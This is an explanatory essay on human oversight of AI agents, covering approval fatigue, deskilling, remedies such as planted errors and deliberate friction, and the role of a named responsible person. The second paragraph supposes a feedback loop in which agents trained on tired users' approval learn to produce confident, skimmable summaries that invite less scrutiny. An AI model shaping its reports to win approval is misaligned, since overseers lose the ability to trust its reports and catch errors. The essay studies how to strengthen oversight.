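AI agents make the overseer's job harder because they take many steps, often faster than anyone can follow. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents also weakens the abilities it requires. The user of a coding agent has to pursue her own goal, approve actions, judge whether each is safe and remember the overall plan. After many requests, she starts approving them without reading, which developers call *approval fatigue*. She also gets less practice at the work itself,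 so she becomes worse at spotting mistakes.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training will reward such summaries, and later users will scrutinise even less.

The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence for it comes from self-reports and from studies of people using AI for tasks such as essay writing, not from measurements of overseers over time. The colonoscopy studies did measure experts' unaided work, but their results were mixed, and nobody has yet shown that the feedback loop occurs.

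Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty remedies for developers and employers but did not test any themselves. Some have evidence from other settings.

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction, such as recording one's own view first or waiting for the advice | Short experiments found less over-reliance, but accuracy did not always improve |
| Questions about a plan's assumptions | Reduced over-reliance in the experiment on AI writing plans |
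| Planted errors | Airports use them to test baggage screeners, but Mitchell and colleagues report no trial with agents |
| Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks | Research on attention supports them, but Mitchell and colleagues report no trial with agents |
| Regular practice without AI | Bainbridge recommended it in 1983, but the studies in this report have not tested it as a remedy |
| Tracking whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes rise | None yet, since this is one of two remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose as new |

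The best-tested remedies act at the moment of a single decision. Practice without AI is the natural remedy for loss of skill, but it may not be enough unless it includes feedback or training. The Polish endoscopists already worked without AI on some days and their skills still seemed to decline, though that study is not conclusive.

Planted errors have an advantage over only watching how reviewers behave, because the correct answer is known. When reviewers reject fewer outputs over time, as the radiologists checking for blood clots did, the cause is unclear. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, lists "forced error" among the measures in its guideline on human oversight.

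Measuring one person this way takes time. With one planted error each working day, a reviewer who caught 16 of 20 in a month would have a measured catch rate of 80%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, and somebody must remove any she misses before they do damage. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use such data to judge staff, and that people who know what is being measured may learn to catch planted errors but few real ones.

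Their simplest recommendations are that the overseer should know the subject, gain nothing from approving the output, and have no target for how much she approves. A scientist supervising an agent that writes her own paper fails the second condition because she gains from every result it produces. A colleague with no stake in the paper could check the main result before submission.

### What a named person adds

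Defenders of oversight can accept that reviewers catch few errors and still want a named person to be responsible for the work. Resnik and colleagues argue that when other scientists can't reproduce a result, someone has to supply the data, explain the method and retract the paper if necessary. An author can do all of this even after missing the error.

Making a named person responsible may also prevent some errors from being made at all. An engineer who could lose her licence has a reason to insist on tests before she allows the software into her office, and may refuse to use it for structures she can't check by hand. Counting the mistakes she found in finished drawings would not measure that benefit. The argument is reasonable, but the size of the effect is unknown because nobody has compared similar offices with and without this responsibility.

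Green's objection still applies when the person has responsibility without power. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such people *moral crumple zones*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame for systems they barely control. A person who is solely responsible may also prefer to keep a problem quiet. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, from the Hastings Center Report, warns that if agents are used more widely, science could lose the insight and courage people need to challenge AI or report wrongdoing. A laboratory that replaces junior researchers with an agent also has fewer people who might report a problem.

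The engineer's seal avoids much of this difficulty because she can withhold it, and where the law requires a seal, the client can't build without it. A reviewer who has to approve 300 outputs an hour and needs a manager's permission to stop the system has no such power. Her employer could give her some by letting her slow the queue, order an independent test or return the system to full approval. If it doesn't, the manager who set the pace should sign instead.
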